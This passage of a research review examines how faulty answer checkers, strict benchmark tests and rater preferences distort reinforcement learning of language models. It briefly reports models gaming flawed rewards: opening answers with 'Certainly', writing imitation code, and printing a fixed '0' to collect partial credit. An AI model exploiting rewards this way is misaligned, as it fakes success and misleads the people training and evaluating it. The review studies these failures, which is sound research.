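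Many real rejections fall between these extremes, because the accepted form varies from question to question and the model never sees the key. Suppose the keys give a range as an interval in 70% of questions and as an inequality in the other 30%, and the checker accepts only the form in the key. Correct answers written as intervals then receive an average reward of 0.7, and those written as inequalities receive 0.3. If the model starts by using both forms equally, the reward formula with $b$ at 0.1 predicts that inequalities will fall to about 2% of its answers. The model would almost stop using a correct form and would still lose the reward on almost 30% of these questions, which would weaken the training signal.

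### The contrast with false positives

The last two rows of the table show how much worse false positives can be. With "Certainly", the models learned to start their answers with that word. Nearly every answer then earned the reward, which left little signal for improving the arithmetic. With "python", the models produced the imitation code described earlier, and accuracy collapsed.

The two kinds of error can also interact. When Egashira and colleagues combined the checker that rejected English with the one that accepted "Certainly", OLMo collapsed. Qwen was only delayed, because it answered in Chinese and so rarely produced the word.

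*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that a checker's reward can rise while correctness falls, and that the training record isn't enough to identify which accepted answers are wrong. The proof assumes that the checker never rejects a correct answer, but the same reasoning applies to rejections. Rejected answers are all logged as zeros, whether they were wrong or correct but unusual, so finding the checker's mistakes requires checking some answers independently.

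This difference in harm complicates the obvious remedy of replacing rigid rules with a language model that recognises equivalent answers. Gupta and Joshi cite measurements by Cai and colleagues in which a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers on MATH-500 and accepted no wrong ones, so $J$ was about 0.90. A language model rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, so $J$ was about 0.50. TinyV re-marks only rejected answers, which limits new false negatives but not new false positives, and Gupta and Joshi note that its false positive rate is unreported.

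### From planted errors to real checkers

Egashira and colleagues' results held across several training algorithms, and the main pattern also appeared in a 32-billion-parameter model. But the task was always arithmetic, and the researchers chose one or two simple faults for the checker. They acknowledge that real checkers may have many faults at once, and that these can depend on the question as well as the answer.

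Real checkers make systematic errors like the ones researchers have planted. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit of four configurations of common mathematics checkers, which accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same set of mathematically identical rewrites. Whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of one configuration's failures. A model could easily learn to avoid triggering errors like these.

There is little evidence that models learn to avoid correct mathematics that checkers reject. Gupta and Joshi give two examples of models learning to get their answers accepted. In one, Qwen switched to Chinese. In the other, which involved a real checker, Math-Verify, models learned to add a box to their answers, which did little harm.

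Xu and colleagues' results suggest that models find it harder to avoid rejected answers when the checker's errors arise naturally. Correct but rejected answers remained common throughout their training runs, whereas Egashira and colleagues' models soon stopped producing the forms that their checkers rejected. One likely reason is that Prime Verifier's mistakes fell into 31 categories, many of which depended on the wording of the answer key. The comparison is loose, though, because Xu and colleagues counted these rejections as a share of all answers. As a model solves more problems, that share can stay high even if the checker rejects a smaller fraction of its correct answers.

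The full recovery of accuracy in the arithmetic task may not carry over either. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, models trained with the uncorrected checker finished 2.6 to 2.8 points lower on average than those trained with the corrected one. Gupta and Joshi also report a modest gain, of 0.8 points, from training with a checker far more accurate than Math-Verify.

The evidence also comes from a narrow range of models. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, and several central results rest on a single run. A direct test of learned avoidance would train models with the original checker and with a corrected one, then compare how often they use a correct form that the original checker rejects, such as an inequality when the answer key has an interval. Xu and colleagues trained such pairs of models but compared their accuracy, not the forms of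 their answers.

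## Software tests that reject working patches

Coding benchmarks can reject working solutions because their tests usually come from programmers who were checking their own fix, and some of those tests check details that only that fix has. This can happen even though the benchmarks run the model's program and test what it does, instead of comparing it with a stored answer as mathematics checkers do.

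### How a benchmark tests a patch

SWE-bench, a benchmark from 2023, takes its problems from 12 open-source Python projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. Each problem begins with an issue, a user's report of a bug or request for a feature. The project's programmers have already resolved it with a pull request, a set of changes that includes both the fix and new tests. The model receives the issue text and the code from before the fix, but not the tests, and has to write a *patch*, a set of edits to that code.

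OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes two groups of tests, all of which a patch must pass. "Fail-to-pass" tests fail on the old code and pass once the original fix is in place, so they are supposed to show that a patch solves the problem. "Pass-to-pass" tests pass both before and after the fix, and catch patches that break something else. Choosing tests this way guarantees that the original fix passes, but not that a different working fix would.

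One problem comes from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code and can also draw diagrams of it. A user complained that the diagrams ignored type hints, which state what kind of value a variable holds. For `a: str = None`, the user wanted the diagram to show `a : String`. The programmers' fix added a function named `get_annotation`, which their tests import by name even though the user's issue report never mentions it.

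Suppose a model writes a patch that draws the right diagram but names its function `read_type_hint`. The benchmark's test file imports `get_annotation`, which does not exist in the patched code, so Python stops with an import error before running any tests in that file. The diagram is never checked, and the patch fails as an empty patch would.

### What OpenAI's audits found

In 2024, OpenAI had 93 software developers screen 1,699 SWE-bench problems. Three developers reviewed each problem, and the harshest judgment counted. They flagged 61.1% of the problems for tests that might reject valid solutions. One test required the exact wording of a warning that the original programmers had agreed on in a discussion the model could not see. OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems that passed the screening, and companies began quoting their scores on it when they launched new models.

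The screening missed many flaws. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published in February, reports an audit of 138 of the 500 problems, which its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and they found serious flaws in 59.4%:

| Flaw | Share of the 138 | Number of problems |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require a particular implementation | 35.5% | 49 |
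| Tests check for features the description leaves out | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other | 5.1% | 7 |

The Pylint problem belongs in the first row. SymPy, a mathematics library, provides an example of the second. One pull request there fixed three separate issues with the same function. The benchmark's description covers only one of them, but its tests cover all three. Models often fixed the issue they were given but failed the tests for the other two.

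OpenAI audited problems that a model often failed, so the 59.4% rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 flawed problems are 16.4% of the 500, and the true share is higher if any of the unaudited problems are also flawed.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and harder tasks. Later in 2026, it also audited the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents investigated these, then a researcher made the final judgments and counted 200 as broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Engineers also reviewed the same tasks, with five assigned to each, and counted 249 as broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation.

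That 30% includes tasks whose tests are too strict and tasks whose descriptions omit or contradict what the tests require. It also includes tasks whose tests check too little, so that incomplete patches pass, which means it is not the share of tasks that reject correct patches. The engineers classified tests that check too little as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents did so in 4.1%.

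Some tests plainly contradict what a correct patch should do. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task that specifies one space while its hidden test requires two. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a blog post about an audit of 100 tasks, describes one whose tests date from when the software's "is not one of" operator wrongly behaved like "is one of", so a model that implements the operator correctly fails them.

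### Understated ability

Flawed tests can make models look less able than they are, give higher scores to models that remember the original fix, or change how models write code. The audits are good evidence that the tests understate ability. A model that fails because it could not have known the name `get_annotation` has not reached the limit of its ability or learned to avoid anything.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, confirmed this by adding missing requirements to task descriptions in SWE-Gym, a collection of similar tasks for training models. With the requirement added, a small model solved a task 2.1 more times in eight tries, on average. On one task, adding a single sentence raised the number of successes from zero to seven. The average number of successes did not change on tasks that they left alone and measured again.

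They also found that tasks a model never solves are often faulty rather than hard. Two language models looked for tests that might reject correct patches, and a test counted as faulty only if it rejected an alternative fix that one of the models had written and considered reasonable. Among the original tasks that the researchers later used for training, 74% of those the small model never solved had such a test, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. These figures may be somewhat too high. Two of the researchers checked 45 of the suspect requirements without knowing the verdicts, and both concluded for only 33 that neither the description nor the existing code settled the matter. But labels that human annotators had made for another study show a similar contrast, 61% against 21%.

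### An advantage for models that remember the fix

A model trained on the original fix can supply details that the task description leaves out. OpenAI noticed this when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company's reviewers had considered almost impossible. The tests for one task require a parameter named `edit_only`, which the description does not specify. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the detail that Django, the web framework being patched, had added a parameter with this name around version 4.1.

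Those 31 tasks account for 6.2 percentage points on a benchmark of 500 tasks. The best published score had risen by about as much in the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%. A human expert on Django might know about `edit_only` too, but such knowledge doesn't help with private code the model has never seen.

To see how common such memorization is, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about the benchmark's tasks. GPT-5.2 reproduced one original fix exactly. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from a second fix verbatim, and Gemini 3 Flash gave details of a third when given only the task's ID. GPT-5 had access to the original fixes and might have leaked them to the models it questioned, so another model checked the most striking cases for leaks.

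The audit therefore shows that models have memorized some fixes, and that the hidden requirements make this memorization useful. It does not measure how much memorization raised any model's score. A model can also match a hidden name by following the project's naming conventions. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to compare copies of a model trained with and without the projects' later code.

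OpenAI found that models had memorised less of SWE-bench Pro, and none could reproduce a complete fix. Yet the best score on the public tasks reached 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that failed all of those could score at most 70%, so the best model must have passed at least about a third of the broken tasks. Some of these passes are explained by tests that check too little, and others may be explained by lucky guesses or memory.

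### Whether strict tests change how models write code

Both audits looked at tests and at finished models, so they cannot show whether training on strict tests changes a model's coding habits. It might, because small edits that leave the surrounding code alone are less likely to fail such tests. *Refactoring*, or restructuring code without changing what it does, often renames or moves functions, and the patch fails if a hidden test uses the old name. A patch can also fail because it raises an error on bad input that the original fix accepts.

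Suppose small patches pass 90% of the time, and equally correct patches that also tidy the code pass 75% of the time. If a model starts by writing both equally often, the reward formula with $b = 0.1$ predicts that the share of patches that tidy the code will fall from 50% to 18%. Some developers leave out the penalty that limits such shifts. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a paper on a series of models trained in mathematics and programming, reports removing it.

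But if the hidden requirements have little in common, the rejections are closer to random errors, which a model cannot learn to avoid. For example, one test might require a certain function name and the next a particular message.

#### Rewarding similarity to the original fix

In *SWE-RL*, Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025) used a reward that directly penalises unusual solutions. Running tests for thousands of projects is slow and expensive, so they compared each patch's text with that of the original fix. A patch in the wrong format received −1. Any other patch received a similarity score between 0 and 1 from a standard Python function, which doubles the number of matching characters and divides by the total length of both texts.

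If the original fix has 100 characters, a working alternative of the same length that shares 40 of them scores $2\times 40/200 = 0.4$. A copy of the original that leaves out one essential character does not work but scores $2\times 99/199 \approx 0.99$, so training would favour it over the working alternative.

Training with the reward still improved the model. Given the files that needed changing, Llama-3.3-70B fixed 5.4% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified before training and 34.8% after. Much of that gain came from formatting, since the untrained model got the format right only 12.2% of the time. But a version trained on worked examples, which got the format right as often as the reward-trained model, fixed only 29.6%.

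Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their reward "may prevent" the model from exploring different solutions that work equally well. They do not report measuring this, and the benchmark score could not reveal it, because strict tests also favour patches that resemble the original. Measuring it would require comparing how varied the model's working patches are before and after training.

Another experiment rewarded only exact copies of the original fix. The average reward was still close to zero when training ended, and the model learned less. When almost no patch can earn a reward, a model learns very little, even about what to avoid, just as it does when a checker rejects every answer.

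*Nemotron-Cascade* replaces most of the text comparison with a language model's judgment. The model is asked whether a patch means the same as the original patch, and the reward is the probability it assigns to "yes", unless the patch matches the original exactly, fails to parse or changes nothing. This should penalise a change of wording less, though it may still penalise a correct fix that takes a different approach.

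#### Changing the reward or the tests

Several studies show that rewards can change how models write code. In *Satori-SWE* (2025), training on text similarity reduced syntax errors but did not improve reasoning. When trained with a learned reward model instead, the model solved more problems but made more syntax errors.

*Agnostics* (2025) comes closer to the question of raising errors. A small model trained on programming puzzles received 0.2 for a program that finished without an error but produced a wrong answer. The model often stopped attempting the problem and learned to avoid errors by writing programs that printed a fixed answer such as "0". However, it was exploiting the credit for wrong programs, and working programs still received full marks.

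*Nemotron-Cascade* reports a penalty on correct work that probably did harm. To stop the model from mixing languages in its reasoning during training on programming problems, the developers gave mixed-language answers a score of −1. Coding performance suffered, so they changed the score to 0. Their likely explanation is that, under the harsher rule, a correct program with mixed-language reasoning scored lower than a wrong program whose reasoning stayed in one language. In a group with only these two kinds of answer, training favoured the wrong program.

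Hidden tests can also encourage good habits. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) describes a task that required default values to work in both named and anonymous functions. Before training, the model tested only anonymous functions, which its code already handled. After training against hidden tests, it first tested the specification's example, which used a named function, and then tried many variants. The paper's explanation is that a model that cannot see the tests does best by checking everything the task asks for. However, the paper compares a model before and after training and does not vary how strict the tests were.

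Zhang and colleagues came closest to a controlled experiment on test strictness. They trained copies of a nine-billion-parameter model on either 512 original tasks or 512 tasks that had passed their audit, matched for difficulty, with three runs for each set. Models trained on the audited tasks scored 2.4 points higher on SWE-bench Verified and 2.7 points higher on SWE-bench Pro.

Dropping the tasks that the model never solved did not bring the same gain, because every patch for those tasks scored zero and so they had almost no effect on training. The harm came from faulty tasks that the model sometimes solved. These tasks supplied about a fifth of the groups that carried any learning signal. In such groups, the reward can favour correct patches that happen to match a hidden detail over other correct patches.

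This is evidence that wrongly rejecting patches during training somewhat reduces a model's ability. It does not show a change in coding habits, because the comparison is between solve rates. The two sets shared 314 tasks, but they differed in more than their tests because the researchers mostly replaced faulty tasks instead of correcting them.

#### An experiment on coding habits

A direct test would keep the tasks fixed and change only how strictly the tests grade them. Researchers would choose tasks whose tests wrongly reject some correct patches, and train copies of one model with three versions of the tests:

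- The original tests.
- Rewritten tests that accept any patch that meets the description, but still reject the same wrong patches.
- The rewritten tests, with correct patches also rejected at random as often as the original tests wrongly reject them.

The third version is needed because any wrongful rejection weakens the learning signal, even if it doesn't teach the model to avoid a particular habit. Each version would need several runs, and the starting model would have to refactor code and raise errors at least occasionally.

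The researchers would then give every copy new tasks for which experienced programmers had decided in advance whether refactoring or raising an error was appropriate. If the copies trained on the original tests refactored or raised errors less often than both other groups when it was appropriate, the strict tests would have caused the difference. Explicitly asking the same copies to tidy the code or check for bad input would show whether they were still able to do it.

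### Why looser tests are not a simple cure

Coding benchmarks also accept many patches that do not work. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write stronger tests for SWE-bench Verified. They applied them to 11,041 patches from the 30 leading systems, all of which had passed the original tests. The new tests rejected 2,184 (19.78%). The top system's score fell from 78.80% to 62.20%, moving it from first place to fifth.

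In one task, a program has to pass a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The original fix converts the password to text first. Twenty-five patches left out this step and still passed, because the original test used only a password that was already text. The new test uses a numeric password. Yu and colleagues' summary of the issue doesn't mention numeric passwords, so one could argue that this test also checks for something unstated.

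Yu and colleagues inspected the new tests for all 500 problems and found that the tests for 53 of them required details specific to the original fix. They corrected these tests before calculating the 19.78% figure. Leaving those 53 problems out gives 1,683 rejected patches, or about 15%. They also examined 100 rejected patches by hand and attributed 47 of the rejections to faulty logic and 35 to incomplete fixes.

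In *SWEPATCHTEST*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how hard it is to avoid both kinds of error. They asked AI systems to write tests for 619 tasks, then ran those tests on about 28,000 correct patches and 55,000 wrong ones. A patch counted as correct if it passed the task's official tests, and the researchers had already removed tasks whose official tests were weak or over-specific. The last column gives $J$, the measure used earlier for answer checkers, which here shows how well the AI-written tests separate correct patches from wrong ones.

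| Model that wrote the tests | Wrong patches rejected | Correct patches accepted | $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.6% | 50.2% | 0.39 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.9% | 66.8% | 0.53 |
| Kimi K3 | 80.2% | 40.6% | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.1% | 76.5% | 0.51 |

GPT-5.6 Sol's tests caught the most wrong patches but rejected half of the correct ones. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote more lenient tests that better separated correct patches from wrong ones. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest share of tasks on which the tests confirmed the original fix and classified every other patch correctly, but that share was only 9.2%.

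During training, partial credit can reduce the effect of a faulty test. *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (2026) found that about 10% of its automatically written tests for programming puzzles were still invalid after filtering. Models learned better when programs received partial credit than when failing a single test meant no reward. The experience reported in *Agnostics* suggests that such credit should depend on right answers, not just on finishing without an error.

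Another remedy is to state the hidden requirement in the task without changing the tests, as Zhang and colleagues did. If the task specifies a function name, for example, it is fair to reject a patch that lacks it. But only 184 of their 588 attempted repairs passed a second audit. SWE-bench Pro's creators had also added lists of requirements to their tasks, and OpenAI still found about 30% of the tasks broken. According to *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, those lists often overspecify the task by dictating details of the original fix that no test checks.

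## Preference ratings that favour familiar wording

Software tests and answer checkers suit tasks where an output either works or fails. No program can test whether a joke is funny or a letter of condolence is kind, so developers ask people which of two answers they prefer and train a reward model to predict their choices. If people slightly prefer familiar wording, the reward model can learn the same preference and undervalue unusual answers that are just as good.

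### From comparisons to a reward

A reward model gives each answer a number. Developers adjust the model until the gap between two numbers predicts how often raters choose one answer over the other. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) sets out the usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(A \text{ chosen over } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}}.$$

If answers A and B have equal rewards, raters choose each half the time. If they choose A 55% of the time, A's reward is higher by $\ln(0.55/0.45) \approx 0.20$.

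Developers then train the language model on this reward, usually with the drift penalty described earlier. A common shortcut, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. It is designed to reach the same best policy.

Suppose a model tells two equally funny jokes equally often, and raters choose the more familiar one 55% of the time. With a penalty strength $b$ of 0.1, the reward formula multiplies the familiar joke's odds by $e^{0.20/0.1} \approx 7.4$. The 55% preference therefore leads the model to tell the familiar joke 88% of the time, up from 50%.

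### Whether raters prefer familiar text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call raters' preference for familiar wording *typicality bias*. They cite psychological research in which people like things more after repeated exposure and judge text that is easy to process as truer and better.

To measure the bias, they used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt in which both answers had the same correctness rating. They measured each answer's familiarity by the average log-probability per token (a word or part of a word) that a base model gave it. The more familiar answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. An answer that was more familiar by one standard deviation had about a 59% chance of being rated higher. Two unrelated base models gave similar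 results.

In four other datasets, checked with five base models, the preferred answer was the more familiar one in about 52% to 62% of pairs. These pairs were not matched on correctness, and in one dataset GPT-4 made the choices instead of people.

The HelpSteer result is the stronger evidence, but answers matched on correctness can still differ in quality. A clear, well-organised answer may be both more helpful and easier for a base model to predict. Length could also contribute, and the analysis did not adjust for it. In public datasets, the longer answer wins 56% to 63% of comparisons, according to figures cited in *Patterning in Practice* (2026). Longer answers also give a base model more context for predicting each later word.

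Language models now make many of these judgments, and they may not share the bias. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) had small models from two families choose the better of two short stories, to test whether training had made them favour predictable ones. No trained model's preference for the more predictable story was even one percentage point stronger than its base model's, though the data could not rule out an increase of about five points on the pairs that differed most.

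### How a familiarity bonus sharpens the choice

Zhang and colleagues write the reward as the answer's true value plus a bonus for familiarity. In the notation used earlier, with $\alpha$ as the weight of the bonus,

$$r(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + \alpha \log \pi_0(y).$$

Putting this into the formula for the best policy gives

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\text{true}}(y)+\alpha\log\pi_0(y)}{b}\right) = \pi_0(y)^{\,1+\alpha/b}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\text{true}}(y)}{b}\right).$$

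The last factor is the same for all equally good answers, so it cancels. Among these answers, training therefore raises each starting probability to the power $1+\alpha/b$ and rescales the results to sum to one. The exponent is 1 without the bonus, which leaves the proportions unchanged, but any positive bonus raises it above 1 and shifts probability from rare answers to common ones.

If $\alpha$ equals $b$, the exponent is 2. A model that starts out producing two equally good jokes with probabilities of 60% and 40% ends up producing them in the ratio $0.6^2$ to $0.4^2$, or 0.36 to 0.16, which is about 69% to 31%.

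| Exponent | More familiar joke | Less familiar joke |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no bonus) | 60% | 40% |
| 2 | 69% | 31% |
| 5 | 88% | 12% |
| 10 | 98% | 2% |

The weights that Zhang and colleagues measured, 0.57 and 0.65, have to be divided by the number of tokens in the answer before they are used in this formula, because they apply to the average log-probability per token and the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For an answer of 100 tokens, 0.57 becomes 0.0057. With $b$ at 0.1, the exponent is then about 1.06, instead of the 6.7 that an undivided 0.57 would give.

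An exponent of 1.06 hardly changes a 60/40 split, but it can matter for long answers because their probabilities differ by much larger factors. If one 100-token answer has an average log-probability per token 0.3 higher than another's, training multiplies its odds relative to the other by about 5.5. The derivation gives the direction of the effect, but the size depends on how long the answers are and how much they differ in familiarity.

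### Asking for several answers at once

When Zhang and colleagues asked a chatbot for a joke about coffee five times, they got the same one each time: "Why did the coffee file a police report? Because it got mugged!" They then tried *verbalized sampling*, in which the prompt asks for several answers, each with a probability. This produced five different jokes, including "Cold brew is just coffee that took a gap year to find itself."

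They tested the method on models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek. For poems, stories and jokes, they collected 30 outputs for each of 100 prompts and scored how much the outputs differed in meaning, from 0 (all alike) to 100. They also asked 40 questions with at least 20 right answers each, such as "Name a US state", and counted how many of the right answers appeared in 100 responses.

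| Task | One answer per request | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems, variety | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories, variety | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes, variety | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |
| Questions, right answers found | 10% | 64% | 67% |

On the questions, 96% of the listed answers were correct, so the added variety was not mostly errors. Plain lists and basic verbalized sampling somewhat lowered the quality of creative writing, especially in smaller models. A version that asked the model to reason first avoided this drop in larger models.

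Much of the improvement came from asking for a list at all. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) likewise found that verbalized sampling did about as well as asking for all the answers. Human raters saw a larger difference for stories, scoring plain lists almost the same as single answers for variety and verbalized sampling higher. A model writing a list can also avoid repeating earlier items because they are in its context, so the variety of a list does not directly measure the variety of the model's separate answers.

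#### How much of the lost variety came back

Measuring how much variety training removes requires the model from before training. Zhang and colleagues had that model for Tulu 3, an openly available family built on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Developers first trained it to imitate example answers, a step called *supervised fine-tuning*, and then applied DPO. The base model's variety on poems was 45.4. With ordinary prompts, it fell to 20.8 after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8 after DPO. Verbalized sampling raised it back to about 30.

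The paper reports that the prompt brought variety to 66.8% of the base model's level. Ordinary prompts already kept 23.8%, so the prompt recovered about 56% of the variety that had been lost.

Under ordinary prompts, DPO halved the variety of the model's responses. Under verbalized sampling, variety was around 30 both after supervised fine-tuning and after DPO. DPO therefore changed what the model wrote by default much more than what it could write when asked for a range of responses.

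In *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) found a similar recovery when they studied a narrower habit, language models' repeated use of a few character names such as Elara and Elias. They had 20 models write stories with blanks for the names and then propose several sets of names with probabilities. On average, this cut the chance that two characters shared a name by 89%.

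#### What the recovery can and cannot explain

A prompt does not change a model's weights, so if a model that always tells the same joke can tell four others when asked for five, it already had the ability. This is good evidence that the model could still produce the variety that prompting restored. Tulu may be unable to produce the other 44% of the variety it lost, or it may need a better prompt. Some of that 44% may also be incoherent writing by the base model that is not worth recovering.

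Restoring a behaviour does not show why it was lost, and here the cause may not be raters' taste. A model that had copied its usual joke from training examples would also have to produce others when asked for five.

### Rival causes of lost variety

#### The penalty for drifting

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, blame the drift penalty. They prove that if a share $p$ of raters prefers one of two answers, the best policy gives that answer a probability proportional to $\pi_0(y)\,p^{1/b}$. If 80% of raters prefer the first answer, 20% prefer the second, and the starting model gives both equally often, then with $b$ at 0.1 the odds in favour of the first answer are $4^{10}$, or about a million to one. The trained model therefore gives the second answer about 0.0001% of the time.

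Any small majority preference among raters grows in the same way, whatever its cause, so the argument doesn't depend on raters liking familiar text. Slocum and colleagues suggest that training would make a model settle on one of two synonyms even when people have no strong preference between them. Under their formula, though, an exact tie would leave the starting proportions unchanged. A familiarity bias matters because it can break many such ties in favour of familiar wording.

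Calling the penalty the cause is also slightly misleading, since removing it would make the model's answers even less varied. The problem is that one number, $b$, controls both how varied the answers stay and how closely they follow the starting model. Slocum and colleagues give variety its own weight, $h$. They trained copies of a seven-billion-parameter model on the same comparisons with DPO and with their method. The DPO model kept calling the doctor in its stories Amelia. Their method produced more variety, and lost less quality than the usual remedy of making the DPO model's word choices more random.

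Because the comparisons stayed the same, this experiment shows that the training objective affects variety whatever the raters prefer, but not that the raters were unbiased. Combining the two papers' formulas gives an exponent of $(b+\alpha)/h$ on the starting probabilities. In the earlier example, where $\alpha$ equals $b$, setting $h$ to $2b$ returns the exponent to 1 and cancels the familiarity bonus. The remedy would therefore help whether familiarity bias or ordinary majorities had reduced the variety.

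#### Imitating example answers

In Tulu 3, about 71% of the lost variety had gone before preference training began. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, found the same in Olmo 3, another open family. They followed two versions, Think and Instruct, across 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning:

| Change, as a share of the base model's variety | Think | Instruct |
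|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | −62 points | −38 points |
| DPO | −4 points | −23 points |
| Reinforcement learning | +4 points | −5 points |
| Variety left at the end | 38% | 34% |

Versions that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning kept 93%. Think had learned from the answers of only two other models, while Instruct's examples came from more sources, which may explain why Instruct lost less at that stage.

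Nik Khah and Bahreini measured how predictable each model family's stories were to a base model from the other family. Surprise per token fell by 9% in one family and 25% in the other after supervised fine-tuning, and DPO did not lower it further. If preference training had pushed the stories strongly towards generally familiar text, they should have become even more predictable to the other family's base model.

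Models can also pick up individual habits from training examples. Mozo Quesada and colleagues cite research that traced one model's recurring stories about Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in its post-training data.

Imitating people does not have to narrow a model's range of answers. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) calculated the ratio of how often two of a model's answers match to how often two people's answers match. A ratio of 2 means that the model has half as many effective choices as people. On three large opinion surveys, three of their four models had typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9 before training. On programming problems, where they measured how similar the programs were, the initial ratios were between 0.74 and 1.64, so some models were more varied than human programmers. Training on enough human answers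 moved the ratios towards 1, whether they started above or below it.

The effect of supervised fine-tuning therefore depends on the examples. Olmo 3's examples came from other language models, including GPT-4, that had probably been through preference training. Raters' tastes could have reached Olmo 3 through those examples, so a loss at this stage does not completely rule out those tastes as a cause.

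#### Narrow choices and biased reward models

Raters can only choose among the answers they see. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) surveyed 15,000 people in five countries about answers written to reflect different values, and compared their choices with the answers of 21 models. The models' English answers matched only 41% of people's preferences. When a model wrote four separate answers to the same prompt, on average only 15% of the sets included one that reflected traditional values, so raters shown the other sets would have had no such answer to choose or reject. Asking for four diverse answers at once raised this to 60%, and models trained on comparisons from such sets learned people's differing preferences much better.

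A reward model can also have biases that its raters lack, since developers usually build it from a pretrained language model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) tested reward models built on Llama and Gemma and found that they ranked some values differently even when trained on the same preference comparisons. Training on more comparisons reduced the gap, but even very large numbers did not always remove it. A reward model could inherit a preference for familiar text in the same way.

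### Taking the preference out of the data

The direct test would be to remove the preference for familiar text from a set of comparisons and retrain a language model on the rest. No one appears to have published such an experiment. Zhang, Yu and colleagues leave correcting reward models to future work.

*Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes one training method that favours answers that are both rare and good, and another that rewards novelty and surprise alongside usefulness. Both methods add a preference for unusual answers, so a resulting rise in variety would show that the reward can influence variety, but not that raters' preference for familiar wording had lowered it.

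Researchers have also tried to remove preferences for formatting. In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025), a reward model trained on comparisons with a formatting bias preferred answers in bold 89% of the time and answers in lists 92.5% of the time. Filtering out the biased comparisons weakened this preference but made the reward model substantially less accurate overall. Two other methods brought the preference close to an even 50% without such filtering.

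An experiment on familiarity would need a control, as the accuracy lost to filtering shows. Researchers could train one copy of a model on comparisons reweighted so that, among equally good answers, the familiar one wins half the time, and a second copy on comparisons reweighted at random by the same amount. If everything else was the same and the first copy kept clearly more variety, raters' preference for familiar text would be a cause. The effect may be limited, since only about 29% of Tulu 3's loss of variety happened after supervised fine-tuning.

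### When the typical answer is the right one

Someone who asks for one joke may be best served by the one most people like, and does not mind that other users get it too. Familiar wording can also be easier to understand, which matters in instructions for taking medicine, for example. Raters who prefer it in such cases are judging correctly, and a reward that matches their ratings does not undervalue correct behaviour.

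Both versions of Olmo 3 trained with supervised fine-tuning and DPO lost 63% of the base model's variety in creative writing, yet a language model acting as judge preferred their stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. The versions trained without those two steps kept nearly all the variety and won only about half of their comparisons. The judge may be biased, and base models are poor at following instructions, but a single reader would probably choose the less varied model.

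Some of the lost variety also comes from models making fewer kinds of error. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, 83% of the loss remained on a test of following precise instructions, but only 38% remained on a set of short programming problems.

The loss of variety matters more when someone needs a range of answers, as in brainstorming or simulating survey replies. "California" is a correct reply when someone asks for a US state, but 100 simulated people who all name California are a poor imitation of the public. A reward calculated separately for each answer does not reflect this failure, because all 100 answers are correct.
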